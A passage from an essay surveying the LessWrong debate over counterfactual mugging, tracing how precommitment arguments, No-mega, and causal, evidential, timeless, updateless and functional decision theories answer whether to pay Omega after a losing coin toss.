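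### What do you owe your past self?

Nesov joined this discussion and admitted that he was "not completely sure" of the right answer to his own problem. He asked why your past self should dictate what you do, arguing that if that self never actually precommitted, you are free to do as you like. He imagined an ancestor 50,000 generations back, with a different psychology and different values, and didn't think you should start acting on that ancestor's preferences. But he also noted that in choosing whether to pay, you determine what sort of person you are, which is more fundamental than a single act.

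MBlume's rule can handle the ancestor, because it depends on what your past self would have promised given your current preferences. It is harder to explain why a past self who shares your preferences but knows less should have any authority over you, since people normally defer to those who know more.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats dilemmas of this family as something like "cooperating with your past self", which it separates from decision theory. That would give some people a reason to pay, just as loyalty gives people a reason to keep a promise. It wouldn't give topynate a reason, because topynate discovered during the exchange with Nesov that they cared much less about their past selves than they had thought.

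### Fifteen murders

In the thread under *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone, apparently MBlume, proposed a version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed heads, Omega might have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence, one as capable as a person and good for humanity. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder fifteen people. One participant answered that they would of course commit the murders if Omega was trustworthy. Another raised the stakes again, to the destruction of the visible universe.

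Yudkowsky then suggested picturing a world where people are used to Omega. He felt much less uncomfortable when he imagined other people there facing similar dilemmas. He inferred that some of what he had taken for a purely ethical barrier was a social one, and he thought the social barrier might protect people just as well.

The test was hardest for a commenter who would have paid the $100 out of integrity, reasoning that people of good character keep their commitments. When asked whether they would also murder fifteen people to preserve their integrity, they answered that they would never have committed to murder in the first place. Their questioner objected that the problem was about decision theory and that the size of the stakes was irrelevant. Another participant rightly pointed out that declining a bet is different from accepting it and backing out. If you would turn down the fifteen-murder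 gamble before the toss, you never wanted to be someone who pays on those terms, so the argument for paying doesn't apply to you.

It does apply to anyone who would accept the gamble beforehand, perhaps because a friendly AI could save far more than fifteen lives. For them, the argument for murder is the same as the argument for handing over $100. In the comments on topynate's post, brianm accepted this and said he would compel his future self to commit murder if he could do so easily and the precommitment was advantageous, although he suspected that his future self would find a way out of it. Topynate thought that doing what you would once have liked to precommit to had only limited value. That is sensible, but if keeping to your earlier plans is worth more than $100 and less than fifteen lives, then MBlume's rule expresses one value among others, and somebody who doesn't share that value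 can keep the $100 without being irrational.

### No-mega

A user called Caspian apparently invented No-mega, a being that is as trustworthy as Omega but rewards the opposite disposition. No-mega describes Nesov's problem to you and predicts whether you would have paid if you had met Omega instead and it had asked for $100. Without asking you any questions or offering you a choice, No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

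Now suppose that you are about to open a magic box. No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays Nesov's game. The two policies are worth:

Paying: (1 - p) × $4,950

Refusing: p × $10,000

Paying is better when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33, which means Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega. A commenter in the thread got 9/29, or about 0.31, by writing $10,000 as 10 and $100 as 1 instead of 0.1.

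Some readers took this as a reason not to precommit at all, since they had no idea whether they were more likely to meet Omega or No-mega. But No-mega withholds the money from everyone who would pay Omega, including people who never precommitted and would decide on the spot, so precommitting is no more dangerous than being disposed to pay. No-mega therefore doesn't refute MBlume's claim that what you would do and what you would precommit to doing are the same question, though one reader thought it did.

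The main reply was that Omega's presence is a given in the problem, so the chance of meeting such a being doesn't matter. Once Omega has appeared, it almost certainly exists, while No-mega is still very unlikely to. Readers likewise accept the eccentric billionaire in Kavka's puzzle for the sake of argument.

That's a fair account of what a thought experiment is, but someone later pointed out that it is an awkward reply for people who want to pay. If you can dismiss No-mega because you have learned that you are facing Omega, you can presumably also use the fact that the coin landed tails, and then paying only loses you money. If you can't use what you have learned, No-mega still counts. Defenders of paying can avoid this problem by treating Omega's game as fixed from the start, so that you learn only how the coin landed. They then have to explain why your past self knows which game Omega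 is playing but not the result of the toss, which is the difficulty MBlume ran into with "perfect knowledge".

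## How did the decision theories proposed in 2009 answer the problem?

The argument over MBlume's rule was about which facts you may use when you compare your options. Under the two standard decision theories, you may use everything you know, and you should keep the $100 once you have heard "tails". During 2009, Yudkowsky, Nesov and Wei Dai looked for a theory under which you should pay.

### Why the standard theories refuse

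Under causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best expected causal effects. When Omega asks for the money, you know that the coin landed tails. You may not know whether Omega would have predicted that you'd pay, but the prediction only matters on heads, so paying costs you $100 and refusing costs you nothing either way.

Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act that would be the best news to learn you will perform. It disagrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor in that problem is right 90 per cent of the time. If you learn that you will take one box, there is a 90 per cent chance that it holds $1,000,000, so you can expect $900,000. If you learn that you will take both boxes, you can expect only $101,000.

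In Nesov's problem, the news that you will pay is also good evidence about Omega, since it suggests that Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads. But you know that the coin didn't land heads, so the expected value of paying is

0 × $10,000 + 1 × (-$100) = -$100

and the expected value of refusing is $0.

Even a causal reasoner would have signed Nesov's side contract before the toss, because signing it would cause Omega to predict payment.

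### The answer Yudkowsky could not derive

In July 2009 Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He had worked out a theory that gave the answers he wanted in Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma without appealing to precommitment. His post lists problems that the theory didn't cover, including Nesov's, with the stakes raised to $1,000 and $1,000,000.

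Yudkowsky thought "Yes" was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, but he had no general theory that produced it. He seemed to want to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he did know. He could describe this informally but not as an algorithm.

His summary of the theory a month later, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), makes the difficulty easier to see. Under the theory, you should choose as though you control the output of the computation you carry out, wherever else it runs. Yudkowsky gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you know what the other one shows, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if Omega predicts you by running your way of deciding, your choice also determines Omega's prediction.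 In Newcomb's problem, this gives you a reason to take one box.

In Nesov's problem, your choice also determines whether Omega would have paid you on heads. But timeless decision theory, applied in the obvious way, still has you update on the coin having landed tails. You then give heads a probability of 0, so the possible payment on heads adds no expected value, and you refuse to pay.

It was unclear whether the theory has to work like this. In a November 2010 thread, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one commenter called the theory underspecified and reported Nesov's claim that you can set it up by hand so that it pays, adding that others were sceptical. LessWrong's reference entry likewise describes the theory's answer as seemingly undefined. Setting it up by hand is not much of a solution, since you have to decide that you want to pay before you know how to set it up.

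A commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed separating evidence about how the game works from evidence about the path you have taken through it. You would use only the first kind to choose a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what you do in each possible situation. The commenter spent four hours trying to formalize this and failed. Still, the proposal makes the distinction that MBlume had needed, because Omega's rules are evidence about the game and the result of the toss is evidence about your path. It doesn't explain why a rational agent should follow that distinction.

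### Where does the 0.5 come from?

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, published within a day of Yudkowsky's post, MBlume took it for granted that you should pay and asked what information should go into the probabilities that justify paying.

In Nesov's version this hardly matters. If your probability of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth

h × $10,000 - (1 - h) × $100

which is positive whenever h is above about 1 per cent. MBlume therefore made the stakes equal. Omega looks at a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided that you would have handed over 1,000 units had it been blue. The marble turns out to be blue, and Omega asks you to pay. A policy of paying was a good one only if red was more likely than blue.

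But which colour is more likely depends on whose estimate you use, and from when. MBlume supposes that you have studied the marble for much of your life, and that your estimate has risen and fallen. Without your knowledge, traders have been betting on the colour in a prediction market, and Omega now shows you a graph of the prices. You could use an old estimate of your own, your most recent one or the market's, and the choice may affect whether you should pay.

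One reader gave the usual advice to do the best you can with all the information you have. Here that means refusing, because Omega has just told you that the marble is blue. Another reader explained that the payers need an unusual kind of probability, one that leaves out some of the facts that brought about your situation. This reader compared the problem to hindsight bias in legal practice, where a court may have to judge how likely an accident seemed beforehand, although everyone knows that it happened. The comparison is apt, but a court can ask what the defendant knew on a particular day, and MBlume's story doesn't specify which day to use.

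A further reply pointed out that MBlume had reached his answer to Nesov's problem by looking at both possible decisions and picking the reflectively consistent one, rather than by calculating it from a general theory. Yudkowsky said he had done no better himself.

### A theory that does not update

In August, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* supplied a method later known as updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision program. The program receives an input containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. It starts with a list of ways the world might work, a probability for each, and a value for each possible outcome.

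For each output it could return, the program calculates what would happen if it returned that output everywhere it runs on the same input. It then returns the output with the highest expected value across the whole list of possibilities. If an observation shows that some possibilities don't depend on the current choice, the program can ignore them, but it never lowers their probability to 0.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, for an AI that begins with $100. He swaps heads and tails. With Nesov's arrangement restored, the AI's possible balances are:

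| AI's output when told "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The averages differ by $4,950, the figure Nesov had calculated from before the toss. When the AI hears "tails", it learns which of its outputs it is choosing, but it still assigns each result of the toss a probability of 0.5, so it pays. This assumes that choosing to pay makes Omega more likely to predict payment. The AI has to establish that by examining how Omega makes predictions, using what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He doesn't explain how the subroutine would work, and he lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

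Dai shows that an agent that never updates can still learn from evidence in the ordinary way. In his second example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the AI has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The best policy is to say 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, just as an agent that updates would. Updating and not updating give different answers in Nesov's problem because the AI's response to one result of the coin toss affects what it receives on the other.

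MBlume's question now becomes a question about the AI's starting probabilities. In the comments, Dai suggested that the AI should do what its creator would want, as if the creator had had time to write down the best response to every possible input. The creator, who doesn't know how Omega's coin will land, would want the AI to pay if it lands tails. One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Under this proposal, 0.5 is the probability of tails as of the day the creator wrote the code. But a person surprised by Omega has no such creator to consult.

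Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of the problems from July. Dai credited Nesov and said he had only understood the solution and restated it more clearly. Nesov said he had been talking about the approach for months and had constructed counterfactual mugging specifically to show where it works well. Yudkowsky named both Nesov and Dai in his summary of timeless decision theory, published a few days later.

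Yudkowsky nevertheless found the theory hard to accept. Suppose a coin is flipped while you sleep. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and an unimaginably large number wake up in green rooms. You wake up and see red walls. Many people would take this as overwhelming evidence of tails. An updateless agent acts as if tails still had a probability of 0.5, because one person wakes up in a red room on either result.

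### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Nesov and Dai soon disagreed about what an updateless agent should ignore. Dai thought such an agent disregards what Omega says about the result but can still learn from its own calculations. Nesov thought it shouldn't update on those either.

Their test case replaces the coin with a digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. You can't calculate the digit now, though you will be able to when Omega arrives.

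Dai argued that you should want your future self to calculate the digit and refuse to pay if it is even. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of you will see that it is odd and hand over the $100, so Omega will reward you. If the digit is even, you keep your money.

In September, Nesov turned his reply into a post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). He takes the 10,001st digit, which is 5. An agent following Dai's advice calculates the digit and is ready to pay. But Omega's offer depends only on what the agent would do if the digit were even. To find out, Omega alters the agent's program, replacing the step that checks the digit with the answer "even". The altered program refuses, and the agent gets nothing.

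If you think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, each rule has the following expected value:

| Your rule | Omega runs your program as it is | Omega replaces the digit with "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if you calculate that the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Dai and Nesov therefore each recommend the best rule for a different version of Omega. Nesov's Omega is closer to the original, in which the reward depends on what you would do if the result were bad. His broader aim was to undermine the intuition that a coin toss could have turned out differently but a mathematical truth couldn't.

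A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would work out what you'd do if 0 were odd. The commenter also argued that even "what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even" has no objective answer, because it depends on how Omega chooses to alter your program. But if Omega asks only what you would do if someone told you the digit was even, it can find an objective answer by giving your program that input.

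Nesov replied that you can find and change your knowledge of a remote digit of pi in one part of your mind, while the evenness of a small number affects nearly everything you know about arithmetic. He regarded this as a difference of degree. The objection has some force, because you learn the result of a coin toss by observation, and Omega can replace one observation with another without deciding which other truths to change.

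Another comment, apparently Dai's, gave a reason to pay that doesn't require imagining that mathematics could have been different. When your calculation gives "even", you can't tell whether the digit is even or you are the altered program inside Omega's test. By this argument, you should act as if you didn't know the digit, and pay.

Nesov was less certain about people than about programs. In the comments he said he had changed his mind a couple of times since posing the problem. At first he thought you should pay, because that followed from the updateless approach. Then he thought you shouldn't, because a human brain probably stops caring about the other result once it learns what happened. By September he was unsure whether the brain does this, and in the meantime he trusted the theory as the better standard.

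A later post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, describes a consequence of his position. Suppose that an AI can't yet calculate the digit and must write a program to answer Omega for it. Writing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is an excellent bet if the AI considers the two equally likely. Consistency then seems to require the AI to keep paying even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to doubt that an agent should never update.

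### Later arguments for paying

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a game Leong and Cousin_it proposed in 2019, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way a coin lands. Always paying leaves you $9,900 better off than never paying, on either result. According to the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI safety research, this suggests that it is a mistake to consider only the result you have seen.

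In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Leong makes the stakes more lopsided. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result and asks for $1. If it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million in damage to you. One reader refused to pay because their counterfactual self doesn't exist. Another replied that the prediction is a fact about the actual world, and that someone who refuses for this reason will be punished whichever way the coin lands.

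Both games show that ignoring the other result can cost you real money, but not that you should pay in Nesov's game. A critic of the 2019 version pointed out that paying in that version can be for your own benefit, because your answers on the two results are likely to match, and a defender of the argument conceded the point. Paying after tails in Nesov's game has no such benefit.

An argument from side bets comes closer. Suppose a payer bets $5,050 on tails at even odds before the toss. On heads, the payer receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, which leaves $4,950. On tails, the payer wins $5,050 and gives Omega $100, which also leaves $4,950. Whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can choose one that leaves the payer $4,950 better off than the refuser, whichever way the coin lands. But you can only place the bet if you know about the game in advance, and then you could just as well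 precommit.

### Not caring about selves that never existed

The simplest defence of refusing to pay is that you don't care about the person who would have received the $10,000. One LessWrong user asked why an agent couldn't have this attitude, given that we can imagine one that likes being hit on the head with a hammer. A comment on *SUDT: A toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes an agent that values good and bad outcomes equally in worlds where it doesn't live. Once Omega announces the result of the coin toss, this agent picks the policy that is best for worlds with that result.

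This attitude is hard to express in Dai's theory, which assigns fixed values to the ways the world could go, because "the world I turn out to be in" isn't one of them. Before the toss, even a selfish agent cares what happens if the coin lands heads, since it may find itself in that world. It stops caring only when it hears "tails", so it would have liked to bind itself beforehand, as topynate wanted to. That instability is a disadvantage, but it doesn't make the agent's values contradictory.

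*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) tries to avoid the dispute about values. It defends functional decision theory, a successor to the 2009 theories, and revives the argument that you may be Omega's simulation. In its comparison case, you wake up in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss you can't remember. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should obviously open it, and asking what to do "given tails" makes no sense, because you don't know how the coin landed. The post argues that Nesov's problem has the same structure if Omega predicts by simulating you.

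An older LessWrong exchange shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on one result of the coin toss, offers $100 on the other, and runs two simulations of you. If you think you are twice as likely to be a simulation as the real person, paying looks profitable, but a policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents per game. The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole reward.

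In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects the simulation argument because the simulation need not be conscious, and a selfish one wouldn't care about the person outside. Nesov's commenters had also raised both objections. The post doesn't discuss Nesov's problem, but its main argument applies there too: once you know how the world is, an act that only makes you worse off is irrational, even if it was useful to be disposed to perform it. Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like functional decision theory may describe the dispositions you would want to have, but holds that decision theory is about rational choice, not how to program an AI. Dai began by asking what program an AI should have. On this view, someone could therefore build Dai's AI, expect it to pay Omega, and still keep their own $100.
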